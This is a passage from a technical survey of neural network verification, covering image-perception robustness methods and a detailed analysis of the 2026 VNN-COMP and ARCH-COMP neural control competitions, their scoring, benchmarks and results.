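Images also contain many numbers. A greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels is barely recognisable, yet splitting the range of each of its 128 pixels in two would give about 3 × 10³⁸ cases.

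### Small changes to pixels

The simplest approach is to check local robustness by letting each pixel in one photograph vary a little. The competition's vision transformers, for example, must give the same answer when every colour value changes by up to 1 step on a scale of 255. An object detector must still locate the object with at least one predicted box.

Such sets are easy to define but poorly describe how camera images vary. If a sharp edge between black and white moves by one pixel, the pixels it crosses change by the full 255 steps. A set that let every pixel change this much would include every possible image. A cloud that darkens the whole scene by 10 steps also falls outside the usual limits. Most of the images within those limits contain noise that no camera would produce. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) note in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative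 Models* that earlier work found noise that steers a taxiing aircraft off the runway, but that this noise does not represent changes in lighting or skid marks.

One of the competition's traffic-sign networks, trained on German signs, recognises 96.45% of German test signs but only 88.17% of Belgian and 81.50% of Chinese ones, even though the test includes only sign types that the countries share.

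### Moving the camera

MetaRoom, a benchmark from Hanjiang Hu and colleagues, tests networks against camera motion instead of pixel noise. The networks sort indoor objects into 20 classes. A dense three-dimensional map of each scene can be used to compute what the camera would see from a slightly different position. Ladner and colleagues give typical limits of 0.00001 metres for movement along one axis and 0.00025 degrees for rotation about another.

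A robot moving at 1 metre per second covers 0.00001 metres in ten microseconds, and 100 times as far during an exposure of a thousandth of a second. Each proof covers 0.00001 metres of movement in each direction, or 0.00002 metres in total, so covering 10 centimetres of travel would take 5,000 proofs. At the competition's average time limit of about three and a half minutes per proof, that could take 12 days.

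Robot tests use much larger camera movements than MetaRoom. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) tests robot manipulation with the camera shifted by up to 12 centimetres and rotated by up to 12 degrees, which is 12,000 and 48,000 times MetaRoom's limits. Covering every combination of shift and rotation would take more than 500 million proofs if each covered a range the size of MetaRoom's.

The benchmark's format makes the problem harder than necessary. A single number, the camera's position or angle, determines all 5,376 values in the image. But the specification gives only the lowest and highest value of each pixel during the motion, so the verifier also has to cover combinations of pixel values that no camera position produces. The same loss of dependency made reachable sets grow in closed loop.

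### A network in place of the camera

Katz, Corso and colleagues keep the dependency by training a second network to imitate the camera. Their example is a small aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second. The controller receives an 8-by-16-pixel greyscale image, estimates the distance p from the centre line and the heading error θ, and sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ.

The imitation camera is a generative adversarial network. During training, a generator produces images while a discriminator tries to distinguish them from real ones. This generator receives the true p and θ, plus two latent variables for whatever the state does not determine, such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible. Joining it to the controller gives one network with four inputs:

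```
p, θ, two latent variables --> generator --> image --> controller --> steering
```

The image is now an internal layer, so the verifier only has to handle ranges of four numbers. Katz, Corso and colleagues divided the values of p and θ into 16,384 cells, bounded the steering angle in each, and worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next. They proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway stays on it if the initial heading error is reasonably small. If that error is under 10 degrees, the aircraft also gets close to the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there.

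These proofs hold only for images that the generator can make. Its training set was 10,000 flight-simulator images of one 200-metre stretch of runway, and covering other weather and times of day remained future work. The latent variables originally ranged from −1 to 1, but the generator often produced flawed images near the ends of that range, so the proofs cover only −0.8 to 0.8.

To check coverage, Katz, Corso and colleagues computed the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator could make. This exposed a poor generator that left out the centre-line dashes, and they used a better one for the proofs. However, the proofs do not cover a real image that differs even slightly from every generated image, and adversarial examples show that a slight difference can change a network's output. Allowing some pixel noise around every generated image would help, and they suggest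 this for future work.

Cai and colleagues extended the method to a car that brakes for a stationary vehicle, using images with 24 times as many values. They divided the possible combinations of distance and speed into 10,000 cells. For a convolutional controller, simulations found 3,463 cells from which the car could crash. Analysing one control step at a time did not prove any of the other cells safe, even where the car was almost 60 metres away and moving at under 0.3 metres per second.

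The cells caused this failure because the analysis treats a whole cell as reachable if the car can enter any part of it. The car moves at most 1.5 centimetres in one step, but that can take it into the next cell, which is 60 centimetres wide, so it seems to advance by a cell per step until it hits the obstacle. Joining three steps into one large network before returning to cells proved 2,669 cells safe and left 3,868 undecided. With a transformer as the controller, the same method proved 5,707 safe and left 776 undecided.

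The braking study's four latent variables each varied by only 0.01 in either direction, so the proofs probably cover very little change in scenery.

### Perception contracts

Another approach avoids describing images at all. In the crosswind example, the proof assumed that the sensor was never off by more than 0.25 metres. A perception contract generalises this assumption by assigning to each true state x a set M(x) of permitted estimates. Li and colleagues define two conditions:

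1. Conformance: in every covered state and environment, the perception software's estimate lies in M(x).
2. Correctness: the closed loop is safe if perception may return any estimate in M(x).

Ordinary reachability tools can prove the second condition because it involves no images. The first condition concerns only the software's inputs and outputs, so the software can be any size. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021), an early paper in this line of work, studied a lane-keeping system whose network takes colour images of 512 by 256 pixels.

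In practice, researchers check conformance by sampling. Li and colleagues analysed an aircraft that uses a camera to find the runway from 2.3 kilometres away. Their algorithm samples positions and lighting conditions, fits a contract to the errors and computes the reachable set under that contract. If the aircraft might leave its approach corridor, the algorithm splits the starting set, removes the lighting conditions with the worst errors and repeats the analysis.

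After 12 rounds the loop was provably safe under the contract, and 92.4% of the sampled estimates conformed to it. With n independent samples, the true rate p and the sampled rate p̂ satisfy

p ≥ p̂ − √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 40,000 samples and δ = 0.001, the true rate is at least 91.5%. Strictly speaking, the formula requires samples that played no part in fitting the contract, and the algorithm appears to use the same ones for both.

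A more serious problem is that the safety proof requires 100% conformance to the contract. In 30 simulated landings, 410 of about 30,000 estimates broke the contract, or nearly 14 per landing. All 30 landings were safe, but this does not follow from the proof, because its assumption failed repeatedly. In a second study, with a racing drone, the sampled conformance rate was only 72.4%, yet all 20 simulated flights were safe.

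The contracts were better at identifying dangerous conditions. Eight of ten simulated landings and 19 of 20 drone flights failed in the lighting that the algorithm had excluded. The algorithm's results also showed that sun glare can hide the runway even when the general light level is close to normal.

A contract can also help while the machine is running, when the true state is unknown. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) work backwards through the contract to find which states could have produced the current estimate, and the controller acts on the riskiest of them. In simulated cruise control, this prevented the safety violation in 33 of 45 previously unsafe scenarios and added 2.8% to the average journey time in the corrected scenarios. They attribute the 12 failures to the perception system not fully conforming to the contract. *Learning-based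 Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) similarly gives the controller a bound on each estimate's error.

### Conformal prediction

Segmentation networks assign a class, such as road or pedestrian, to every pixel. The underwater vehicle from the first section uses them to interpret sonar, and Farrell and colleagues report that its developers verified those networks. For many larger segmentation networks, exact and over-approximate methods run out of time or memory. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode of the verifier NNV for such cases, which relies on conformal prediction.

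The method needs a set of allowed images, a probability distribution over them and a score for each output, such as its distance from a typical output. The tool draws m images (the calibration set), runs the network on each and sorts the scores. If a new image comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the order. With 99 calibration images, the new score has at least a 95% chance of being no higher than the 95th smallest calibration score.

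That 95% is an average over possible calibration sets, and a particular set may give less. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) therefore reports both the coverage, which is the share of new images within the limit, and the confidence that the calibration set achieved it. When the tool uses the largest of the 99 scores as its limit, coverage is below 95% only if none of those scores is in the worst 5% of the distribution. The probability of that is 0.95⁹⁹, or about 0.6%, so the confidence in 95% coverage is about 99.4%.

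The limit on the score gives a set of outputs, which the tool uses to calculate which pixels keep their class. One score can cover the whole image, which avoids having to combine separate guarantees for each pixel. If each of 10,000 pixels is correct with probability 99.99%, the usual way of combining the guarantees is to add up the 10,000 error probabilities of 0.01%. The total is 100%, so the combined result guarantees nothing about the whole image.

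A simple box around so many outputs is often too loose. Hashemi and colleagues enclose a batch of sampled outputs in a convex shape, then use the calibration set to bound how far other outputs lie outside it. In tests on street scenes and medical images, this gave tighter results than earlier methods.

Unlike a proof, the guarantee permits failures. A conformal guarantee with 99.9% coverage of evenly distributed inputs could be correct and still miss the spike in the first section, which occupied 0.08% of the input range. The guarantee also holds only if new images follow the calibration distribution. If the tool calibrated with random noise, the guarantee does not cover noise chosen by an attacker or fog that was absent from the samples.

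### How large the verified networks are

The following competition benchmarks from the report by Ladner and colleagues show how size and freedom of input trade off.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Numbers that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Taxiing controller with generator | 203,000 | 4 |
| MetaRoom | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 |
| Generated images of a car ahead | 500,000–68 million | 5 |
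| VGG16 | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 |

VGG16, a well-known image classifier, is the largest network, but its 18 queries concern changes to chosen pixels in individual photographs, and some change only one pixel. The transformers are unusually small, with two or three layers. They classify only about 60% of their test images correctly and use a simpler form of normalisation than usual. One also had a small amount of certified training.

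Models that control robots and cars directly from images can be much larger. OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model from 2024 that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements, has 7 billion parameters. Nvidia's driving model Alpamayo 1, released in early 2026, has about 10 billion, more than 130,000 times as many as the larger of the two transformers.

Developers can test models of this size even when proofs are infeasible. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) runs each vision-language-action model through 13,200 simulated episodes, which combine 40 tasks with 22 kinds of disturbance at three levels of severity and five random seeds. Conformal prediction could add a guarantee to such tests, because it only requires running the model, whatever its size. But the guarantee would apply only to tasks and disturbances drawn in the same way as the tested ones, and people want general-purpose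 robots for places and tasks that nobody has tested.

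## The neural network verification competition (VNN-COMP)

Developers of a verifier usually test it on a few networks, often ones they assembled for that purpose, and choose which rival tools to compare it with. König points out that several teams have therefore claimed to have the best method without any direct comparison between their methods. VNN-COMP, established in 2020, provides that comparison by running every tool on the same problems. Its organisers publish the problems, results and scoring scripts.

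### How the competition works

An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. Anyone can propose a benchmark by supplying networks, specifications and a program that generates instances from a random seed, so that the organisers can produce new ones for the final run. Kaulen and colleagues report that in 2025 teams had to choose their tools' settings before they could see the final test sets.

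The teams that enter tools vote on the proposed benchmarks. A benchmark goes into the regular track if at least half of the teams vote for it, and into the extended track if at least one team but fewer than half do. Each track has its own ranking.

All tools run on rented Amazon machines that cost the same. A team can choose a machine with 64 virtual processors and no GPU, or one of two machines with fewer processors and a GPU. In 2026, ten tools used a GPU machine and three did not.

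Whoever proposes a benchmark also sets its time limits, which should total no more than six hours. This could be six instances of an hour each or 100 instances of 3.6 minutes each. In Ladner and colleagues' statistics, two of the 2026 benchmarks exceeded this total, LinearizeNN with 15 hours and ml4acopf with 11.5 hours.

A correct answer earns 10 points, whether it is a proof or a counterexample. A wrong answer costs 150 points, and a timeout, a crash or "unknown" counts as zero. Speed has earned nothing since 2025, as long as the tool finishes within the limit. The organisers then convert the points into a score for each benchmark:

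score = 100 × (the tool's points) / (the best tool's points)

A negative total becomes a score of zero. The final result is the sum over all benchmarks, so each benchmark has equal weight however many instances it contains. A single instance therefore counts for more in a small benchmark than in a large one. In 2026, one correct answer was worth 8.3 points to the best tools on cersyve, which has 12 instances, and 0.09 points on safeNLP, which has 1,080.

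SoundnessBench is a set of 60 instances that includes deliberately hidden counterexamples. Its results show how the scoring works. Vibecheck gave 14 proofs and 39 counterexamples, all of which the organisers accepted. α,β-CROWN gave 14 proofs, 45 counterexamples and one wrong answer.

| Tool | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 53 × 10 = 530 | 100 |
| α,β-CROWN | 59 × 10 − 150 = 440 | 100 × 440/530 = 83.0 |

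α,β-CROWN had six more correct answers but lost, because one wrong answer cancels 15 correct ones. Had it answered "unknown" instead, it would have scored 100 and Vibecheck 89.8. A tool's score thus depends partly on its rivals' mistakes.

The penalty also decided third place in 2026. NeuralSAT gave 963 correct answers on safeNLP, but the organisers counted another 86 as wrong, so it scored zero on that benchmark. If it had answered "unknown" in those 86 cases, it would have gained 89.2 points and finished about one point ahead of PyRAT.

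### The 2026 results

Eleven teams entered 13 tools. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and the highest possible score was 2,400.

| Place | Tool | Score | Instances solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 94% |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 92% |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 79% |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 78% |
| 5 | NNV | 1149.5 | 1,991 | 59% |
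| 6 | CORA | 1055.5 | 1,776 | 53% |
| 7 | Bright | 1000.5 | 2,048 | 61% |

Bright, a new tool from the University of Kent, solved more instances than NNV or CORA but placed below both. It supports only ReLU networks with ordinary or convolutional layers, so it entered only 11 benchmarks and scored nothing on the rest.

α,β-CROWN's 94% does not mean that it could solve 94% of the problems an engineer might bring to it. Almost a third of the instances come from safeNLP, where a network with one hidden layer classifies sentences, for example to recognise when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. Other instances are artificial. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built one benchmark by translating random logic puzzles into networks. ReluSplitter, from George Mason University, rewrites a network into an equivalent one with more undecided neurons, which makes the same property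 harder to prove.

Those who propose benchmarks also choose how difficult they are, and this choice can greatly affect the share of queries a tool solves. In Konstantin Kaulen's tests of his hard image problems, α,β-CROWN timed out on only 5% of the queries. For the competition, he kept the same networks but sorted the queries by running time and drew 60, including 18 on which α,β-CROWN had timed out. It solved 63% of this selection.

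The most surprising result was on the vision transformer benchmark, where ACT, a University of New South Wales tool that finished tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN managed 123 and Vibecheck 111. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT's total set the score of 100 and α,β-CROWN received 61.5. ACT may have a much better method for these networks, but the organisers rejected ten of its answers on other benchmarks, and the transformer benchmark is poor at exposing false proofs because its designers had removed the images that were easy to attack.

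The extended track had six benchmarks with 245 instances. α,β-CROWN received credit for all of them and scored 600, ahead of Vibecheck with 574 and PyRAT with 478. Only three other tools scored any points. Four of the benchmarks required the new version of VNN-LIB, which probably kept some teams from entering.

In three of the six benchmarks, every solved instance had a counterexample. One of these tests monotonicity in the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, and four tools found counterexamples to all 50 instances. The nonlinear cruise-control benchmark was better balanced, with roughly two proofs for every counterexample, and the three leading tools each solved at least 49 of its 50 instances.

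### Vibecheck

An AI system wrote the code of Vibecheck, the tool that came second. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University developed it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. The name refers to "vibe coding", in which a person describes what a program should do and an AI system writes the code.

Most of Vibecheck's methods are well known. It combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and the slope optimisation of α-CROWN. For splitting, it uses a GPU-based branch-and-bound solver that its developers describe as "maybe new".

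Vibecheck matched α,β-CROWN's score on 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks. More than half of the 65-point gap came from traffic-sign recognition, where α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 22. Bak and Wehbe also worked on the 2026 version of nnenum, Bak's older star-set verifier. It finished 11th with 489.3 points. Comparing the two tools' scores somewhat favours Vibecheck, because nnenum runs without a GPU and handles fewer kinds of network.

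No person wrote Vibecheck's code line by line, which gives extra reason to worry that its proofs might be wrong. The organisers recorded no wrong answer from it in either track. It also solved all 100 of Manino's logic puzzles, whose answers are known in advance, and half of those required a proof. The evidence is weaker for most of its other proofs, because an error would be discovered only if another tool found a counterexample.

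The result is better evidence of what an expert can achieve with AI than of what a beginner could, because Bak has developed verifiers for years and could judge what the agent produced. The conditions also suited a programming agent well, since several rival tools have public code and the benchmarks offer thousands of test problems on which an agent can measure its progress. Vibecheck is good evidence that an AI system can implement and combine published methods under these conditions, but weak evidence that it can invent better ones.

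### Benchmarks from robots, vehicles and aircraft

Many of the benchmarks concern databases, power grids, malware or the classification of everyday photographs, and are unrelated to autonomous systems. Eight of the regular benchmarks are related to robots, vehicles or aircraft, and together they contain 566 instances, about a sixth of the total. In the table below, the "inputs" column shows how many numbers the network receives, and the last column shows the share of instances that the best tool solved.

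| Benchmark | What the network does | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | Keeps a quadrotor hovering | 275 | 6 | 80 | 100% |
| Cersyve | Certifies that controllers are safe | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | Advises aircraft on turns | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| LinearizeNN | Steers a taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | 4 | 60 | 100% |
| cGAN | Generates images of a car ahead | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 21 | 95% |
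| Collins RUL | Predicts when an aircraft part will wear out | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 | 100% |
| MetaRoom | Recognises objects in a room | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | 100 | 99% |
| Traffic signs | Recognises road signs | 905,000–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 45 | 80% |

The best tools solved nearly every problem with six inputs or fewer, even when the network had millions of parameters. In this group, the number of inputs seems to matter more than network size. The size of the input range also matters, and MetaRoom's high share reflects its extremely small camera movements.

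LinearizeNN connects the competition to the study of closed loops. Bak and Ali Arjomandbigdeli approximated the taxiing controller from the previous section by a set of linear formulas, each valid in one region of the input. The verifier must show that the network's output stays within a given margin of the formula:

Ax + b + lower margin ≤ network's output ≤ Ax + b + upper margin

If that holds, a reachability tool can replace the network with a linear formula plus some noise, which is much easier to follow through time. Nine tools verified or refuted all 60 instances.

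The Collins RUL networks, from Collins Aerospace, estimate the remaining useful life (RUL) of parts such as bearings or hydraulic pumps, so that an airline can replace a part when it is worn instead of at fixed intervals. Some properties require the estimate to stay stable when sensor readings change by 5% to 40%. Others require it to change in the right direction, or to lie in a given range under given conditions. Although the networks have hundreds of inputs, the stability properties vary only 2 to 16 of them, which helps explain why seven tools solved every instance.

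The traffic-sign networks have weights restricted to −1 and 1, which saves memory and energy in a vehicle. They were the hardest of the eight benchmarks. α,β-CROWN's 80% came entirely from counterexamples, and no tool proved any instance. The benchmark tests each of its three networks on only three photographs, with five sizes of pixel change for each photograph.

### Earlier editions

The competition grew out of a 2019 workshop. α,β-CROWN has won every edition since 2021. The 2022 edition had 12 tools and 12 benchmarks, and half of the benchmarks were about the robustness of image classifiers. In 2025, eight teams entered and one withdrew, so seven tools competed on 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. NeuralSAT came second that year, followed by PyRAT, CORA, NNV, nnenum and SobolBox, a tool that searches for counterexamples by sampling.

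All seven tools returned in 2026. Vibecheck's arrival pushed NeuralSAT out of second place, and PyRAT also passed NeuralSAT after moving from a CPU-only machine to one with a GPU. NNV stayed fifth, and CORA dropped to sixth.

These changes are weak evidence of how much any tool has improved. A score of 2,344 in 2026 is not comparable with a score from 2025, because the number of benchmarks has risen by half and each tool's points depend on the best rival. Even benchmarks with the same name may change. The current CIFAR-100 benchmark, for example, keeps only two of its original four networks. ACAS Xu has kept its original properties, but the best tools already solve every instance, so it can't show any further progress among them.

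Ladner and colleagues suggest that future competitions include scored benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year. A fixed set would help, but teams could tune their tools to it over several years, so the benchmarks would need new instances and ideally new networks of similar difficulty.

### Who chooses the problems

Participants have an interest in which benchmarks count, and a team can propose problems that suit its tool and then vote for them. In 2026, developers of competing tools proposed at least 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven, one of them with outside collaborators.

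As a rough check on whether this helped α,β-CROWN, the table compares the four leading tools' average scores on the seven benchmarks from α,β-CROWN's developers with their averages on the other 17.

| Tool | Average on the seven | Average on the other 17 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| Vibecheck | 92.3 | 96.0 |
| PyRAT | 54.4 | 84.3 |
| NeuralSAT | 50.4 | 80.7 |

α,β-CROWN owes its lead over Vibecheck entirely to benchmarks that other people proposed. Removing the seven would leave the first four places unchanged, though CORA would overtake NNV for fifth. The suspicion that α,β-CROWN wins because it sets its own exam is therefore wrong, at least for 2026.

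But the seven benchmarks do widen the gap to the other tools. PyRAT trails α,β-CROWN by about 16 points on the other benchmarks and by about 38 on these. These seven may be harder, or they may favour the linear bounds that both α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck use. It is unclear from the scores which explanation is right. CORA came eighth on its own team's benchmark, so the team gained no visible advantage from it.

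Seven of the 11 organising committee members listed on VNN-COMP's website for 2026 develop tools that competed, so they too have a stake in the results. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, and the committee reduces the risk of bias by publishing its data and scripts. In 2026 it also released the evaluation software, so other researchers can rerun the comparison on their own machines. None of the ideas that Ladner and colleagues list would change who votes.

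### Tuned tools and default settings

Developers know most of the networks well in advance. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) scheduled the benchmark vote for 29 May and the tool deadline for 30 June, though teams eventually had until mid-July. Random seeds prevent developers from preparing for individual instances, but developers can still adapt a tool to each benchmark. NNV's developers, for example, choose a different sequence of methods depending on the networks. NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no such tuning, which makes its fourth place more impressive.

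An engineer with a new network will usually start from the default settings. König notes that most verifiers have dozens of settings and that choosing them well takes expertise and computing time. The competition therefore measures how well a tool performs when its developers tune it. This is useful for researchers who want to know which methods work, but it probably overstates the performance an ordinary user will get. The organisers want to reduce tuning in future editions.

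Running instances one at a time may also put tools without GPUs at a disadvantage. König says that these tools can run a separate query on each processor core, whereas a tool with a GPU typically uses the whole GPU for one query. With thousands of queries to run, a tool without a GPU might therefore perform better on a 64-processor machine than the ranking suggests. The organisers are considering a mode that gives tools instances in batches, which could capture some of this difference.

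### Tools that complement one another

A ranking also does not show which instances each tool solves. Suppose tool A solves instances 1 to 90 out of 100, tool B solves 1 to 88, and tool C solves 86 to 100. By count, B is nearly as good as A and C is far behind, but someone who already has A would solve ten more instances by adding C and none by adding B.

König uses two measures to show this. A tool's marginal contribution is the number of instances that a collection of tools would no longer solve without it. In the example, it is zero for B and ten for C. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages a tool's contribution over every order in which the tools could be added to the collection. B's Shapley value is above zero because B would help someone who did not yet have A.

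By these measures, the leading verifiers complemented one another, as his ReLU results had already suggested. In his figures for networks with tanh neurons, for example, the CPU-based tool VeriNet solved 556 of 600 queries about handwritten digits, while two GPU-based tools, α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB, solved 319 between them. Of 600 queries about small colour photographs, VeriNet solved none and the other two solved 497. A ranking by total would have favoured the GPU tools and hidden VeriNet's strength on digits.

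There was less room for this in the 2026 competition. α,β-CROWN failed on only 209 of the 3,373 regular instances, so all the other tools together could have added at most 6%. If ACT's transformer proofs are correct, they solve at least 77 of those 209. The two results are not directly comparable, because König used older versions with default settings, while the competition used tuned tools on different problems. An engineer who cannot tune α,β-CROWN as its developers do is probably working in conditions closer to König's.

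## The competition for neural control systems (ARCH-COMP AINNCS)

ARCH-COMP, the competition of the annual workshop on Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems (ARCH), has a category for neural networks that control a plant in closed loop, which VNN-COMP does not cover. The category is called AINNCS, for "artificial intelligence and neural network control systems", and has run every year since 2019.

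The organisers call it a friendly competition, with no points, penalties or winner. Participants choose the benchmarks on an online forum that anyone can join. Each team runs its own tool on them, and the teams write a joint report. Sasaki and colleagues published the latest report in July 2026, with results for four tools on 12 benchmarks.

### Hardware and tuning

*ARCH-COMP’26 Repeatability Evaluation Report* (Holzinger and Ladner, 2026) describes how teams submit their results. Each team packages its tool with all the software it depends on and uploads the package to a website. A server runs the tool and returns the results and a log. The team can fix problems and resubmit before the package goes into a public archive, where one script repeats the whole evaluation. All four neural-control tools passed this repeatability check in 2026.

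Every tool in this category has run on the same server since 2023, whereas VNN-COMP teams can choose a machine with or without a GPU. The server has a 64-core processor and 995 gigabytes of memory. Its published specification lists no GPU, and the lack of one probably slows CROWN-Reach and immrax, which can both use a GPU.

A fixed server makes it easy to compare a tool with its own earlier versions. CROWN-Reach took 3,465 seconds on the quadrotor in 2024, 3,485 in 2025 and 3,466 in 2026. These times vary so little that a large drop in a tool's time almost certainly comes from new software or new settings.

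Comparing the times of different tools is harder, mainly because of tuning. ARCH-COMP teams know every starting set and property in advance and can tune for each one, whereas VNN-COMP draws new instances after teams have fixed their settings. JuliaReach's error tolerance, for example, ranges from a billionth on the pendulums to 0.5 on spacecraft docking. The reported time covers only the final run, not the search for settings that succeed. Some tools also analyse the pieces of a starting set in parallel, while JuliaReach analysed the 240 pieces of one problem sequentially.

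In 2024, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues proposed also comparing tools on unseen problems, without tuning. Holzinger and Ladner report that the category for linear systems has begun experimenting with secret benchmarks, but the neural category still used only known ones in 2026.

### The benchmarks

| Benchmark | States | Hidden layers of the controller | Time span | Control steps | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
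| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 of 20 neurons | 5 s | 50 | Keep a safe distance |
| TORA (a cart on a spring, steadied by a rotating weight) | 4 | 3 (three controllers) | 20 s or 5 s | 20 or 10 | Stay in a box, or reach one |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 1 of 500 | 10 s | 50 | Reach a target |
| Vertical collision avoidance | 3, plus the previous advice | 5 of 20 (nine networks) | 10 s | 10 | Stay over 100 feet above or below another aircraft |
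| Single pendulum | 2 | – | 1 s | 20 | Keep the angle within limits from 0.5 s |
| Double pendulum | 4 | – (two controllers) | 1 s or 0.4 s | 20 | Keep angles and their rates within limits |
| Airplane | 12 | – | 2 s | 20 | Limit sideways position and three angles |
| Attitude control of a rigid body | 6 | 3 of 64 | 3 s | 30 | Avoid an unsafe set |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 of 64 | 5 s | 50 | Reach a height and hold it |
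| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 of 256 | 40 s | 40 | Obey a speed limit that rises with distance |
| Navigation | 4 | 2 of 64 (two controllers) | 6 s | 30 | Avoid an obstacle and reach a goal |
| Cart and pole | 4 | – | 10 s | 500 | Be almost still and centred from 8 s |

Sasaki and colleagues do not give layer sizes for the controllers marked with a dash, but state that no network has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers.

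### Adaptive cruise control

The first section gave the equations for the two cars, in which acceleration lags behind the command, and the safety rule. For five seconds, the gap must stay at least 10 metres plus the distance the following car would travel in 1.4 seconds at its current speed.

The car ahead starts at a position between 90 and 110 metres, travelling at 32 to 32.2 metres per second. The following car starts between 10 and 11 metres, travelling at 30 to 30.2 metres per second. Both cars start with zero acceleration. The car ahead then receives a constant acceleration command of −2 metres per second squared, while the network sets the following car's acceleration command every tenth of a second.

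All four tools proved that the following car obeys the rule. The fastest, immrax, took 0.12 seconds, but its proof assumed a command that changes continuously. JuliaReach took 0.49 seconds, CROWN-Reach 2.9 and CORA 3.2.

The property is easy to satisfy. In the worst starting state the gap is 79 metres, almost 27 metres more than the required 52.3. Even a controller that always commands zero acceleration would satisfy the property. The car ahead would slow to about 23 metres per second and travel about 139 metres in the five seconds, while the following car would travel about 150, so the gap would still exceed the required distance by about 15 metres. To violate the property within the five seconds, a controller would have to command an acceleration of about 0.9 metres per second squared throughout.

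The proof is therefore weak evidence of how well the network drives. A car that ignored the braking of the car ahead would pass the test and break the rule less than two seconds later. The braking command was two and a half times as strong in the study by Tran and colleagues, where adding a little friction coincided with every checked case becoming unsafe. The benchmark is more useful as a test of whether a tool's bounds stay tight through 50 uses of the network.

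### The 2026 results

The 12 benchmarks contain 23 instances, because some have several controllers or starting conditions. In the table, "holds" means at least one tool proved the property for the full starting set, and "fails" means one found a counterexample. Times are in seconds. A question mark means the tool reached no verdict, and a dash means its developers reported no result.

| Instance | Verdict | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
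|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Holds | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| TORA, ReLU | Holds | 9.0 | 2.9 | – | 65.6 |
| TORA, sigmoid | Holds | 4.7 | 7.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| TORA, tanh | Holds | 2.4 | 5.9 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Unicycle | Holds | 8.0 | 10.5 | – | 7.1 |
| Collision avoidance (8 instances) | 3 hold, 5 fail | All 8, under 0.3 each | All 8, under 0.4 each | – | 4 of 8, under 0.1 each |
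| Single pendulum | Holds | 4.1 | 0.6 | Fails, 0.03 | 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | Holds | ? | 67 | – | 825 |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" | Fails | 5.6 | 1.2 | – | 0.4 |
| Airplane | Fails | 6.8 | 6.1 | – | 1.9 |
| Attitude control | Holds | 5.2 | 3.2 | Unclear, 0.9 | 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | Holds | 33 | 3,466 | – | Smaller set only, 9.5 |
| Navigation, standard | Holds | 412 | 135 | – | ? |
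| Navigation, robust | Holds | 2.3 | 22 | 33 | 7.6 |
| Docking | Open | ? | – | – | Smaller set only, 7.5 |
| Cart and pole | Open | Smaller set only, 227 | ? | – | – |

Together, the tools proved 14 instances and refuted seven. CROWN-Reach settled all 21, CORA 20 and JuliaReach 15. immrax reported on only six. It got the opposite result on the single pendulum because it used continuous control. For attitude control, its results table lists a violation but the text describes a proof, so that result is hard to interpret.

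The tools' speeds varied greatly from problem to problem. CORA verified the quadrotor problem about 100 times faster than CROWN-Reach, but could not verify the double pendulum problem that CROWN-Reach verified in about a minute.

Some failures come from how the benchmarks are set up. The airplane's angles may start at 1 radian, which is also their limit, so any increase violates it. The "more robust" controller for the double pendulum fails, but it is tested against tighter limits than the "less robust" one, so the two verdicts do not show which controller is better.

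The collision-avoidance counterexamples are less serious than they sound, because they show only that two aircraft are at similar heights while still at least 15 seconds from meeting. The benchmark defines a near collision as less than 100 feet of vertical and less than 500 feet of horizontal separation. The property checks only the vertical part, and only for the first ten seconds of an encounter that starts with the aircraft 25 seconds from meeting.

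The proofs for this benchmark are also narrower than the original property, which lets the pilot choose among several accelerations at each step. They cover only a pilot who always picks the middle acceleration or one who always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest. The second strategy may not be the worst case, because a choice that looks worse now can trigger better advice later.

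### The two open problems

No tool has proved the docking property, which requires that the spacecraft's speed never exceed 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance, for the full starting set. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the rule's nonlinear form, which no other benchmark property shares. The margin is also very thin. At the closest starting point, the limit is 0.403 and the starting speed can be as high as 0.396, so even a slight over-approximation in the first seconds crosses the limit. JuliaReach proves the property when its developers halve the range of each starting velocity, which makes the margin much wider.

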